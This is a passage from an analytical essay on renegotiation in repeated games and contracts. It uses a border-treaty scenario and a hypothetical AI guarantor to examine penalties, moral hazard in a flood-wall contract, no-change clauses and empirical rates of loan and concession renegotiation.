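The penance is less secure if the states can pay each other. North loses 8 from it and South gains only 6, so both would be better off if North paid South 7 to skip it. If South bargains badly, it may settle for little more than 6. North would then have gained 6 at once and paid about 6 a round later, which makes the breach profitable if North discounts the future. Patient states could lengthen the penance or replace it with a large enough fine. They couldn't both gain by waiving a fine, because South would receive exactly what North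 paid.

In other games, the second condition rules out many outcomes. For example, if two firms agree to keep prices high and buyers always choose the cheaper seller, a price war hurts the firm that punishes as well as the firm that starts it. Farrell and Maskin found that the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than about 32 per cent of it. With a more uneven split, no credible punishment would stop the firm with the smaller share from breaking the agreement. They also describe a version of stone-scissors-paper in which both players lose if they pick the same thing. The player being punished can always get at least as much as the punisher, so no cooperation survives.

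Some recent work on cooperation between AI agents still relies on threats that don't account for renegotiation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language-model agents in social dilemmas, includes a proof that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support cooperation. In the proof, after any deviation, the players switch to an outcome that all of them like less, possibly forever. The proof is valid under its assumptions, but agents that can renegotiate would have a reason to abandon that punishment, and the theorem does not cover that case.

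Fines meet the second condition easily. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) compares them with price wars in a cartel. Every member loses from a price war, so the members are tempted to ignore a violation, but the other members gain from a fine and will insist on it. The difficulty is getting the offender to pay. The fine has to be backed by a further punishment that works without the offender's help, and the members might be tempted to renegotiate that punishment too.

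Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, showed that two players can overcome this difficulty without an outside enforcer if they are patient and rich enough. Their proof assumes that each player's wealth in every round is more than three times the largest payoff at stake. Their solution is also *strongly* renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that an offender might find a very lopsided punishment unfair and refuse to pay, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They reply that the imbalance is not clearly unfair if it arose only because the offender broke an agreement it had freely made.

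A guarantor that already holds the deposit doesn't need the offender's cooperation to collect a penalty. This may be its main advantage over two states that rely on remembering and punishing each other's violations. Klimenko, Ramey and Watson (2008), in *Recurrent trade agreements and the value of external enforcement*, reached a similar view of trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization. In their model, countries negotiate continually, and cooperation collapses unless an outside institution supports it. The institution can't coerce anyone, but it can restore the incentive to cooperate through direct penalties and delays in settling disputes.

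### Barrett's limit on the size of a treaty

Punishment becomes harder to sustain when more states share the benefits of an agreement. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) applied Farrell and Maskin's test to treaties that provide a benefit no state can be excluded from, such as a stable climate. Each of N identical states either cooperates or defects. If z of them cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets −c + dz, where c > d ≥ b > 0. Every state gains when another cooperates, but each would do better by defecting.

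The states follow a rule called Getting-Even, under which a state cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other state. One that defects once must therefore cooperate alone for a round while all the others defect. During that round each punisher gets b. If they forgave the offender immediately, everyone would cooperate and each would get −c + dN. The punishers will go through with it only if b is at least that large, which gives the limit

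N ≤ (b + c)/d

The border zone fits this model if we add 2 to every payoff, with b = d = 8 and c = 14. The limit is 2.75, so two states can sustain the agreement and three cannot. A state that keeps its troops out lowers its own payoff by 6 and raises each other state's by 8. In the original units, three states that all comply get 8 each. If one breaches and then does its penance, the other two get 6 each during the punishment. They would rather forgive it and take the 8, because the third state has made cooperation too valuable for them to suspend.

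The limit varies widely. With b = d = 3 and c = 4, only two countries can cooperate fully. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, four can, and with b = d = 1 and c = 149, 150 can. In the last case, though, each of the 150 gains only 1. Barrett concluded that nearly worldwide cooperation can sustain itself only if the total gain from it is small. On this account, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded partly because banning the chemicals was so clearly worth the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if others did not, which left the treaty relatively little to add.

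A reliable guarantor would not necessarily remove the limit. Barrett tested something close to this by assuming that every country obeys any treaty it signs. When b equals d, the limit stays the same, because countries can still refuse to sign. For example, there might be five countries, with b = d = 3 and c = 4. If four sign and cooperate, the fifth gets 12 by staying out and 11 by joining, so it stays out. For the same reason, others leave until only two signatories remain.

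The four could threaten to stop cooperating unless the fifth country joins. The fifth would then get 0 outside the treaty, so it would prefer to join. But if it stayed out anyway, carrying out the threat would take the four from 8 each to 0, and they would ask to be released from it. The fifth country knows this, so a guarantor could make the threat credible only by refusing to release them.

Barrett's model leaves out differences between countries and barely covers partial cooperation. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) tested two of its predictions in the laboratory. Having many parties is also not always a problem. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, studied groups in which many partners punish a player who has cheated one of them. If everyone can see what everyone does, the chance to renegotiate does not weaken enforcement.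 The difference from Barrett's case is probably that partners in such a group can stop dealing with the cheat and carry on with one another, whereas a country cannot withhold a cleaner atmosphere from one offender. Where an agreement consists of separate dealings, an AI guarantor that reports every breach to all the parties might therefore achieve a lot without holding any deposit.

### Whether asking for forgiveness counts against the asker

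The argument so far assumes that either state can suggest a waiver without risk. A supporter of harsh penalties might object that the suggestion is evidence of bad faith. If North crosses the border and then asks South to waive the penalty, perhaps South should conclude that North never meant to comply, and treat it more harshly. North would foresee this and not ask, so the penalty would stand.

Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, showed that players can sustain a convention of this kind. In their example, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, get 0.5 each from a bad working relationship. Ann could propose a better one that gives them 1 each, but if Bob refuses, they move to an arrangement that gives him 2 and Ann nothing. Bob would refuse, so Ann never proposes it. Both stay at 0.5, although they can talk freely and neither is hiding anything.

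The convention would also work in the border zone. If North owes South 10 whenever North asks for a waiver and South refuses, South will sign only for more than 10. A waiver would save North only 10, so the two won't agree on one.

The objection is weak as a reading of North's motives, though. North would ask for its deposit back whether it had planned the crossing or a patrol had got lost, so South learns almost nothing from the request about which happened. South would learn more from records of the crossing, and from the fact that North had asked permission before it went in.

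The two governments can also easily hide who asked. If they settle everything in private and send the guarantor a request signed by both, it has no proposer to penalise. South could report North's approach and collect the 10, but a rule that pays South for reporting is just another forfeit paid to the victim, and it would be simpler to pay South the original forfeit.

South must also be willing to refuse when the time comes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) examines a model in which one party makes proposals and the other may veto them. Concern for future dealings makes restraint credible up to a point. But if the future matters enough, a party that is supposed to veto a proposal during a punishment prefers to accept it, because accepting can end the punishment. So the threat to refuse may fail in the relationships that both sides value most.

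Other theorists assume that a failed proposal has no consequences. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, let players negotiate at the start of each round, and what happens after a disagreement does not depend on who proposed what. Safronov and Strulovici note that this assumption, together with unlimited payments between the players, leads to efficient results. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) makes a related assumption about players who act through computer programs that can respond to one another. It argues that nobody has a reason to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate if the program otherwise behaves as it would have done. That seems right, but it does little to help South, because North wants to take advantage of South's willingness to forgive, not punish South for it.

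If players always forgive quickly, a player with more to gain by cheating can get a larger share. In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) assumes that two players return to efficient cooperation whenever they can and keep punishments as short as possible. In games where punishment hurts both sides, each player's share is then proportional to what it could gain by deviating. A firm in a cartel may therefore want lower production costs, because cheating would then be more profitable and the other firm would have to concede it a larger share. The result does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where punishment need not hurt both sides.

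People do seem to hesitate before asking to renegotiate. In an experiment by Krupka, Leider and Jiang, reported in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, many subjects did not try even though they had nothing to lose strategically. Counting on the same reluctance from governments with billions at stake, or from AI systems that negotiate for them, would be risky. A convention strong enough to stop them from asking would also prevent useful requests. Safronov and Strulovici found that bad arrangements can survive indefinitely this way, and that letting the parties pay each other can make this worse, because they can then fine whoever proposes a change. Under such an arrangement, the first government to suggest letting the rescue boats into the flooded border zone would be fined.

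## Why the best agreement in advance can look wasteful later

Renegotiation can weaken an agreement even if nobody breaks it and everybody wants the change. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier to skip the test. But pupils who expect her to cancel it have little reason to study.

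An agreement often creates good incentives by committing people to something that will be wasteful later. After they have acted, they can all gain by cutting out the waste. If they foresee this from the start, the incentive fails. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) credits Dewatripont with first making this general point, in 1989.

The freedom to improve an agreement later can leave the parties worse off. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that it can never help parties who are able to write terms for every eventuality. Such parties could put any useful change into the original agreement, so the power to renegotiate gives them no new options. It also removes some options, because they can no longer rely on any plan that they would later agree to abandon. The argument leaves out the benefit of using renegotiation to fill the gaps that real agreements have.

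Lending is another of their examples. Suppose a bad project needs a loan of 1 in each of two years and returns 1.5 at the end. It loses 0.5 overall, so nobody should start it. After a year, however, the first loan cannot be recovered, and a second loan of 1 will bring in 1.5. A lender who could not tell good projects from bad at the outset will therefore make the second loan, even if the original terms ruled it out. People with bad projects know this, so they apply for the first loan.

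### A contract for a flood wall

In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) worked out what happens when one party's effort is hidden. Their model has an employer and a worker, but it also fits a contract that South might place with an AI guarantor. South hires a small firm to build a flood wall for the villages in the border zone. Nobody can see how carefully the builder packs the earth inside the wall. The wall survives the next flood with probability 0.8 if the builder is careful and 0.4 if the builder is careless.

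Taking care lowers the builder's utility, economists' measure of how well off someone is, by 1 unit. The builder's utility from pay is the natural logarithm of that pay, so pay of 1 gives a utility of 0 and pay of 2.72 gives a utility of 1. Halving the builder's pay therefore hurts as much as doubling it helps, so the builder dislikes risk. South is rich enough that only the average cost matters to it. If the builder turns the job down, its utility is 0.

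Since South cannot pay for care directly, it has to pay more if the wall holds than if it fails. Care raises the chance of success by 0.4. To make care worth its cost of 1, the gap in utility between success and failure must therefore be at least 1/0.4, or 2.5. The builder will accept the job only if its pay gives it an average utility of 1, enough to cover the cost of care. The cheapest contract that meets both conditions gives a utility of 1.5 after success and −1 after failure:

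0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1

In money, the builder gets 4.48 if the wall holds and 0.37 if it fails, which costs South 3.66 on average. These payments make the builder just willing to take care, and a slightly larger bonus would make the builder prefer to.

Once the wall is up, the builder can no longer affect the result, but its pay still depends on the next flood. A flat payment of 2.72 would give a careful builder the same utility as the original terms, 1, and save South 0.94 on average. A flat payment of 3 would leave both better off than the original terms. If they ask the guarantor to make the switch, both signatures are genuine and neither side has broken a promise.

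The table shows the builder's utility after subtracting the cost of care.

| What South pays | Careful builder's utility | Careless builder's utility | South's average payment to a careful builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.48 if the wall holds, 0.37 if it fails | 0 | 0 | 3.66 |
| 2.72 either way | 0 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 1 either way | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A builder who expects the switch does better by being careless, because it gets the 2.72 either way and doesn't lose the unit of utility that care takes. South would then be paying a careful builder's wage for a wall that will probably fail.

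### Why care becomes random

South will anticipate this too, so it won't offer flat pay of 2.72 to a builder who was probably careless. Fudenberg and Tirole found that in equilibrium, where each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, the worker chooses at random whether to work hard. The employer then offers a choice between safe pay, meant for workers who made little effort, and risky pay, meant for those who worked hard. In the flood-wall example, the safe pay is 1, the risky pay is the original 4.48 or 0.37, and the builder is careful with probability at most 0.38.

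That limit comes from what South would gain by offering new terms after the work is finished. South would like to make the risky pay less risky, because a careful builder would accept a lower average in return. But a careless builder would then prefer the risky pay to the safe pay, unless South also raised the safe pay.

Suppose South raises the utility of the safe pay by a small amount ε, which costs it ε if the builder was careless. It can then lower the utility of the success payment by ε/2 and raise that of the failure payment by 2ε. A careful builder is no worse off, and a careless one still has no reason to choose the risky pay. If the builder was careful, this saves South

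0.8 × 4.48 × ε/2 − 0.2 × 0.37 × 2ε ≈ 1.65ε

South will leave the contract unchanged only if 1.65x is no greater than 1 − x, where x is the probability that the builder was careful. This requires x to be at most about 0.38. Above that level, South would renegotiate, and the builder would lose its reason to take care.

Suppose a wall that holds is worth 20 to South and one that fails is worth nothing. If the parties could not change the contract, South would get an average of 16 − 3.66, or about 12.3. With renegotiation it gets about 9.0. The freedom to renegotiate therefore lowers South's average payoff by about 3.3 without benefiting the builder, whose utility is 0 in both cases.

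An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), shows that a firm need not choose its level of care at random. If builders differ slightly in their cost of taking care, and South cannot see the difference, those with lower costs take care and the others do not. The employer may also overpay workers who are less averse to risk than this builder, because overpaying can raise the share who work hard.

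Fudenberg and Tirole thought that executive pay fitted their theory, though they called this a casual impression. Many managers could choose to turn a bonus they had already earned into stock options, whose value depended on the firm's future. Of the 100 largest American corporations in 1980, 83 had option plans and only 14 had plans that restricted when managers could sell their shares. Firms may have had other reasons for preferring options, such as tax.

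### Who proposes the change

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the employer proposes the new terms. Ma (1994), in *Renegotiation and Optimality in Agency Contracts*, let the worker propose them and found that renegotiation then does no damage. That result requires a restriction on what the employer may conclude from a proposal. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, explains that if a worker asks for safer pay, the employer infers that the worker made little effort.

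In the flood-wall contract, South would treat a request for flat pay of 2.72 as a sign that the builder had been careless. South expects a careless builder to accept flat pay of 1, so it refuses to pay more. A careful builder will not accept less than 2.72, so it keeps the risky pay, and the incentive to take care remains.

Matthews (1995), in *Renegotiation of Sales Contracts*, reached a similar result in a different way. The worker first buys the project and so bears all the risk. In the wall example, the builder would pay South a fixed sum and receive the full 20 if the wall held. After finishing the work, the builder would propose safer terms. Both sides plan on this renegotiation, so a guarantor that refused every change would leave the builder with more risk than either side intended.

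Wickelgren shows that these better results disappear if there are several rounds of bargaining and the employer makes the offer in even one of them. Effort is then no higher than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, because any employee, hard-working or idle, can wait for the employer's turn.

The outcome is worse still if nobody knows when bargaining will end, as with a wall that might face its first flood next month or in three years. When a builder chooses the risky pay, South learns that the builder was probably careful and has a reason to offer safer terms. This gives careless builders a reason to choose the risky pay too and wait for the offer. To discourage them, South has to expose careful builders to even more risk, and the highest possible probability that a builder takes care falls below 0.38.

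A guarantor could try to preserve Ma's result by accepting proposals only from the builder, but the parties can hide who proposed a change, just as they can with a waiver. Attar and colleagues designed a mechanism with a private coin toss that makes the employer's offers unprofitable, but an ordinary contract lacks this protection.

### Jolls's case for binding both parties

Contract changes had troubled lawyers for some time when *The Law of Contract Modifications*, a 1984 article by Varouj Aivazian and colleagues, described a paradox. Courts have reason to distrust a change because one party may have extorted it, but also to respect it because the parties know their own interests. Davis credits the article with what seems to be the first analysis of how a change can be good ex post, once the parties have acted, but bad ex ante, when they sign.

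Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the law should take the ex ante view more seriously. Lawyers usually see a contract as each party binding itself to the other. Jolls thought the parties should also be able to jointly commit not to make a change that both will later want.

One of Jolls's examples is sharecropping, in which a farmer works someone else's land for a share of the crop. The share rewards the farmer for ploughing and weeding that the landowner cannot watch. After the weeding is done, the harvest still depends on the weather. The landowner can usually bear that risk more easily, so both may want to replace the farmer's share with a fixed sum. But a farmer who expects that change from the start has less reason to weed. Jolls thought the same problem could arise in almost any relationship in which one person works for another, dislikes risk, and has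 to wait to see the results. Managers' pay is another example.

Jolls mainly proposed that the law should allow at least sophisticated parties to write contracts they cannot modify. The landowner and the farmer wrong nobody by settling on a fixed sum in July, but they have a problem in March because they both know they will be free to do so.

The argument is convincing for sharecroppers and flood walls, but it depends on one party being more averse to risk than the other. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, if the worker does not mind risk, flat pay saves the employer nothing and renegotiation does no harm. Two great powers that can bear losses equally well would have less reason to trade risk after signing a treaty. They might still want to remove other waste, such as inspections that have served their purpose.

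Joint commitment can also benefit the parties at other people's expense. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a firm that agrees to give its workers high severance pay, which would make it costly to lay them off and cut output. Rivals may then stay out of the market. If one enters anyway, the firm and its workers both want to drop the severance pay. Rivals are more likely to stay out if the agreement cannot be changed, but customers then lose the benefit of competition.

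Davis doubts that many parties want an unchangeable contract. *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?* (Schmitz, 2005) shows that refusing to enforce such a clause can lead to more effort.

### A guarantor that can see the work

All of this assumes that nobody can observe effort. An AI guarantor might watch every truckload of earth go into the wall, and could then reward care directly. It would pay 2.72 for careful work and 1 for careless work, whatever happened in the next flood. A careful builder would bear no risk, so the two sides would have no wasteful term to renegotiate. South would also save the 0.94 it would otherwise pay the builder for bearing risk.

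The objection is correct about any action that the guarantor can observe well, and there the guarantor has a real advantage over a court. Davis describes a web developer whose client can see that a site looks good but could not prove it to a judge. They might agree that the developer will make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That would reward good work, but if the client refuses, both will want to bargain again rather than waste the site. If both sides trusted an AI guarantor to judge the design, it could simply pay the developer for a good one.

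Even imperfect observation would help a lot. Suppose the guarantor's inspection correctly identifies careful and careless work nine times out of ten, and the builder's pay depends only on the inspection result. The cheapest contract then costs about 2.86, close to the 2.72 of perfect observation. If the parties can renegotiate after the work but before they learn the result, the probability of care can reach about 0.80, compared with 0.38 when pay depends on the flood. If the guarantor reports as soon as the work ends, the parties have no time to renegotiate.

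Much would remain hidden from the guarantor, however. It can count the hours an engineer spends checking a design more easily than it can tell how hard the engineer thought about it. If a company promises to search its new AI model for dangerous flaws, a half-hearted search and a thorough one may produce the same clean report. States also keep inspectors, human or artificial, away from some of their military sites and networks. When the guarantor can't observe what was done, an agreement may still have to reward results that arrive much later.

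A guarantor may also see everything a party does without knowing how much the party minds doing it. Dewatripont and Maskin study this problem using a firm that buys insurance against bad times. The insurer cannot see how profitable the firm is, so the contract pays out only if the firm employs fewer people than would be efficient. In good times, the firm would lose more by cutting jobs than it would gain from the payout, so the cuts are evidence of hardship. But once the firm has cut jobs in the first year, the insurer knows that times are bad. Further cuts would be wasteful, and both sides want to avoid them.

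The border states could face the same difficulty if South agrees to give North money in hard times. Suppose North can claim the money only by closing a border market for two years. Each year of closure costs North 1 if it is in trouble and 4 if it is prospering, and South gains nothing from it. If the terms are fixed, South can offer up to 8 without tempting a prosperous North to claim. But if South will let North reopen the market after a year and keep the money, a prosperous North can claim at a cost of only 4, so South cannot safely offer more than that. South could offer 8 again if North were unable to reopen the market early. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly find that, in employment, rigidity can be valuable when the parties are free to renegotiate.

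More observation can make matters worse. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) point out that it can only help parties who can bind themselves never to renegotiate. If they can renegotiate, they may learn of a change worth making. In their earlier article, Dewatripont and Maskin found conditions under which a firm and its insurer do better if the insurer cannot see how many people the firm employs in the first year. The insurer then knows less about the firm when deciding whether to propose new terms. In some agreements, an AI guarantor that sees a great deal might therefore serve the parties better by not disclosing what it has seen until the terms have been carried out.

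## What is lost when an agreement cannot be changed

Dewatripont and Maskin's case against renegotiation applies to parties who can write terms for every eventuality, which real parties cannot do. North and South, for example, may have forgotten to make an exception for flood rescues. Under a no-release rule, parties cannot correct such omissions later, so how much they lose depends on how much the original agreement leaves out.

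### What the first draft leaves out

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* surveys legal tools for agreements that people sign before advanced AI arrives and want to keep in force afterwards. It gives several reasons why agreements have gaps. Bargaining over remote possibilities takes time and money, and it can give offence, as when a buyer asks a proud seller to accept terms about the seller's own bad faith. People also overlook bad outcomes, and they underestimate how long a project will take even when their earlier projects ran late. They also cannot be sure how a court will apply what they write. Even if it would be best to excuse a seller once her costs rise by more than 127 per cent, a clause saying so is of limited use if the court cannot measure those costs.

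An AI guarantor could draft clauses for thousands of unlikely events with little effort, and the parties could ask it before signing how it would rule on each one. But these measures help only with events that somebody can describe in advance.

O'Keefe distinguishes three ways of not knowing the future. Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. Under *indeterminacy*, they do not know the possible outcomes. Someone who rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has cannot say whether a 7 is possible. *Unfamiliarity* can remain even when the outcome is certain. A traveller may know that she is going to Uzbekistan and still have little idea what she will find there.

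The border states can deal with uncertainty about floods by adding a flood clause. Indeterminacy is harder to deal with, because a treaty that bans "troops" may not cover a machine that nobody has invented yet. Unfamiliarity would affect two governments that expect advanced AI within ten years and agree now on how to divide its benefits. Even if they are right that it is coming, they may badly misjudge what they will want when it does.

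O'Keefe advises parties to leave some decisions until later, when whoever makes them will know more. The parties agree now to be bound by those decisions and set limits on them. One way to do this is to write a standard instead of a precise rule. An American court enforced a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because it could compare the work with the publishing trade's standards. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against.

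The parties can also agree in advance to renegotiate after certain events. A 1994 model contract for exploration and production in Qatar required talks if new laws affected the contractor's finances, to preserve the contract's "economic equilibrium". But such a clause does not oblige the parties to reach an agreement, and a party that has grown stronger since signing may refuse terms it would once have accepted. O'Keefe suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if the talks fail.

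A guarantor with a no-release rule could still honour clauses like these, because they are part of the original terms. But they only help if the drafters notice which matters to leave open, and somebody has to decide those matters later. The parties can let the guarantor decide, which gives it discretion over them, or they can decide together. Deciding together uses the same power that a no-release rule denies them on any matter they forgot to mention.

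### When the parties see more than the guarantor

Renegotiation can be useful even when the agreement has no gaps. In the flood-wall contract, nobody could see how carefully the builder packed the earth, and the freedom to change the terms weakened the builder's incentive to take care. But Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, showed that renegotiation can make people better off when the employer learns something about the worker's effort that it cannot prove to a court.

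Suppose South's engineer visits the site every day and knows whether the builder was careful, but the guarantor cannot verify what she reports. The contract still ties the builder's pay to the next flood. Once the wall is up, South offers to replace that pay with a flat sum just large enough for the builder to accept, 2.72 if the engineer saw careful work and 1 if she did not. The builder still gains 1 unit of utility by taking care, which is enough to make up for the effort, so the builder still has a reason to be careful. South again saves 0.94 on average.

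In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, by contrast, South has to guess how the builder behaved, and the harm comes from that guessing. A guarantor that blocked every change would therefore protect the parties when neither can see the other's effort, but it would cost them money when they can.

The loss arises only where the guarantor sees less than the parties do, which may be common in the most sensitive agreements. Two governments might let each other's engineers into a weapons laboratory but refuse to admit an AI system that records everything. They would know more than the guarantor about how well each had complied, but could use that knowledge only if they themselves could change the terms.

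### A ban that both parties sign

Schmitz built a model in which two rational parties with the same information sign a clause that forbids changes and end up with less to share between them. The model is a counterexample to one possible defense of no-release rules, that the parties should decide for themselves because a clause they both sign is presumably good for them.

In a version with small numbers, South hires a builder to put up two walls, one after the other. Each wall holds with probability 0.8 if the builder is careful and 0.4 if not, and a wall that holds is worth 6 to South. Care costs the builder 1 per wall. This builder does not mind risk, but it has no savings, so South cannot fine it when a wall fails. To make care worthwhile, South has to pay a bonus of 2.5 for each wall that holds, which leaves a careful builder with an average gain of 1 per wall (0.8 × 2.5 − 1).

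To keep some of that gain, South can announce that it will pay no bonus for the second wall if the first fails. The builder then has an extra reason to take care over the first wall, so South can cut the first bonus to 1.5. But whenever the first wall fails, the builder does careless work on the second. By then South would do better to restore the bonus, which would raise its average gain on the second wall from 2.4 to 2.8, and the builder would gladly agree. South's threat therefore works only if somebody stops South and the builder from changing the contract.

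| | South's average gain | Builder's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor enforces the ban on changes | 6.32 | 1.00 | 7.32 |
| Guarantor allows changes | 5.60 | 2.00 | 7.60 |

The builder signs either way, because it has no better offer. The ban moves money from the builder to South and wastes 0.28.

But Schmitz also gives a case where the ban raises the total. Suppose South could earn 6 from a different project. Without the ban it would get only 5.6 from the walls, so it would choose the other project and the builder would get nothing. With the ban it would build the walls, and the total would be 7.32 instead of 6.

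The loss in the first case depends on the builder being poor. A builder with money could pay South in advance for a better contract, and the two would then choose the terms with the largest total benefit. So the result matters less for two great powers than for a lender and its borrowers, or a rich state and a poor neighbour. When an AI guarantor serves parties this unequal, the fact that both signed a no-change clause is weak evidence that the clause benefits them jointly.

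### How many parties want an unchangeable contract

If bans on changing an agreement were very valuable, people should be trying hard to get them, but Davis argues that few people are. One reason is that a useful ban needs exceptions, which are difficult to write. For example, a web developer and a client may want to be able to change the fee after an unusually severe downturn, but struggle to define such a downturn in advance. Asking for a ban can also weaken a party's bargaining position, because a client who wants one may appear to have few other developers to turn to.

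Besides noting the absence of court cases, Davis looked at agreements that do restrict changes. The collective agreement in American professional basketball limits how teams and players may renegotiate, but apparently mostly to protect the league's salary caps. Only the limits near the end of the season were hard to explain without some concern about incentives. Many government bonds require every creditor to consent to certain changes. Some scholars think this discourages governments from bluffing about whether they can pay, while others attribute the requirement to accident and inertia. Davis also worked out how parties could use a trust to make changes very costly, but knew of nobody who had done so.

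Davis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". Parties may not bother to write a clause they expect courts to ignore, although they often write clauses barring oral changes, and courts have ignored those too. The belief that nobody uses the trust device rests partly on the reactions of academic audiences and a small group of senior New York lawyers. These people could also rely on courts and business reputations. Rival states have weaker substitutes for a binding promise, so companies' lack of interest is weak evidence of what states would want.

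Another of Davis's arguments carries over to AI guarantors more easily. A landlord may expect a sharecropper to ask for new terms when scarce labour weakens the landlord's position. The landlord then has a reason to propose a ban on changes, even if the ban would harm the sharecropper more than it helped the landlord. A sharecropper who does not understand the clause may sign it. Davis thinks it may be sensible to make bans available but costly to set up, so that only parties with a lot to gain will bother. Davis claims only a "plausible justification" for the present law.

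### How often long agreements change

Parties to long agreements often change them where the law allows. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 credit agreements that American listed companies signed between 1996 and 2005. Borrowers and lenders changed the amount, interest or length of 75 per cent of these agreements before they fell due, and of more than 90 per cent of those meant to last over a year. The average agreement was for $450 million over 3.3 years. A renegotiation typically changed the amount by $193 million and the length by 2.1 years, up or down.

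Fewer than 18 per cent of these renegotiations were connected to a missed payment or a broken loan condition. Most followed news about the borrower's prospects, its other sources of money or the wider economy. The sample covers only loans large enough that companies had to report them, and only the first renegotiation of each.

Banks change the terms of smaller loans less often. *Debt flexibility* (Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues, 2025) used regulators' records of 391,000 loans from large American banks and found that 42 per cent had their interest or length changed. Changes were made to 56 per cent of loans from a group of lenders but only 37 per cent of loans from a single bank, although one bank should be easier to bargain with than several. The paper attributes about half of this gap to the cost of monitoring, which is roughly the same whatever the size of the loan. Banks therefore watch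 large borrowers closely and adjust their terms as news comes in, while small firms get rigid contracts that make it harder for them to survive a shock. An AI guarantor that monitored cheaply and was willing to agree to changes could give small firms the same flexibility.

Renegotiation has a much less encouraging record in public infrastructure. In a concession, a government hires a company to run a road, port or water system, usually for 15 to 30 years. *Granting and Renegotiating* (Guasch, 2004) examined more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean from 1985 to 2000. Governments and companies had renegotiated 30 per cent of them, after only 2.2 years on average. The share was 55 per cent in transport and 74 per cent in water. An update, *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014), put the overall share at 68 per cent and the average time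 before renegotiation at one year. According to *Renegotiations* (2014), a book chapter on public-private partnerships, Mexican taxpayers had to pay more than $8 billion after the renegotiation of highway contracts from the late 1980s.

Some of these changes were responses to real shocks. Operators earned local currency and often owed dollars, so devaluations like Argentina's in 2001 damaged their finances. But many were cases of hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence on a deal to extract better terms. A mayor seeking re-election might cut water charges once the company had paid for the pipes. Companies made low bids to win a contract, then demanded more from a government that could not easily replace them. In the updated figures, companies started 61 per cent of renegotiations and governments 26 per cent. Users were worse off on average.

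In Guasch's sample, only 8 per cent of the concessions awarded without competitive bidding were renegotiated. Guasch and colleagues explain that companies that negotiate directly with a government secure better terms at the start, so they have less reason to renegotiate. In the auctions, companies seem to have benefited from making promises they did not expect to keep, because they could expect to renegotiate later.

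A high rate of revision is poor evidence that revision is valuable. It does show that a no-release rule would bind the parties in most long loans and many concessions to terms they would otherwise have changed. Nobody knows whether those parties would have done better overall under such a rule, because nobody has observed the same agreements with changes forbidden. The International Transport Forum, in *Public Private Partnerships for Transport Infrastructure*, concluded that renegotiation can help after unforeseeable events but should be rare when the contract is set up well.

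Even a change that only moves money from one party to the other may do some good. Choi and Triantis (2025) point out in *Designing Contract Modification* that a party that expects its bargaining position to improve may put off signing until it does. If it can reopen the terms later, it will commit sooner, and both sides can begin to invest and share risks. A state that expected to take the lead in AI might likewise sign earlier if it could renegotiate as it grew stronger. But its rival wants a guarantor because it fears the other's growing strength, and terms that follow the balance of power would give it little protection. Choi and Triantis accept that changes can undermine what a contract is meant to protect, and think a duty to bargain in good faith can limit the harm.

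### The freedom to change one's mind

The economic models take the parties' aims as fixed, but people revise their aims. Bagchi argues that anyone who reasons with limited knowledge should keep reconsidering the values behind earlier promises. An employee who agreed not to disparage her company may later form strong views about the place where she spends most of her time. She changed her mind because she kept thinking, though other people may call her fickle.

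Dori Kimel defends promising on the grounds that autonomy matters most in the weighty decisions that shape a life, and that promises protect those decisions from passing whims. People can also hedge, for instance by promising only to try. Bagchi replies that the earlier self decides whether to hedge, and someone who has no doubts when making a promise will not hedge it. A promise that lapses whenever the promisor changes their mind is also worth little to anyone else.

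Bagchi concludes that contract law should be more lenient than the private morality of promises. Some people admire constancy and others want room to change, and a liberal state should not favour one ideal by enforcing promises for their own sake. But changing one's mind does not entitle anyone to impose losses on others. This weakens North's case for leaving the border agreement unilaterally. It is a much weaker objection to a mutual release, in which both sides have reconsidered and each accepts what it loses.

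People also exercise autonomy when they choose to be bound, so a guarantor that releases people who once asked it never to do so overrides their earlier choice. This argument is a good defence of a ban on release that lasts for a season or a few years. It is weaker over several decades, because the people living under the agreement will know far more than those who signed it, and may not be the same people.

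### An enforcer that never dies

Ordinary agreements have ways out that nobody wrote into them. A company can often break a contract and pay damages. Courts sometimes excuse people when events have made performance impracticable or pointless, and O'Keefe describes a similar doctrine in treaty law, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"). An injured party may decide not to sue. Over the decades, institutions lose interest in old promises or disappear. None of these is dependable, but together they make it unlikely that a bad agreement will last for centuries.

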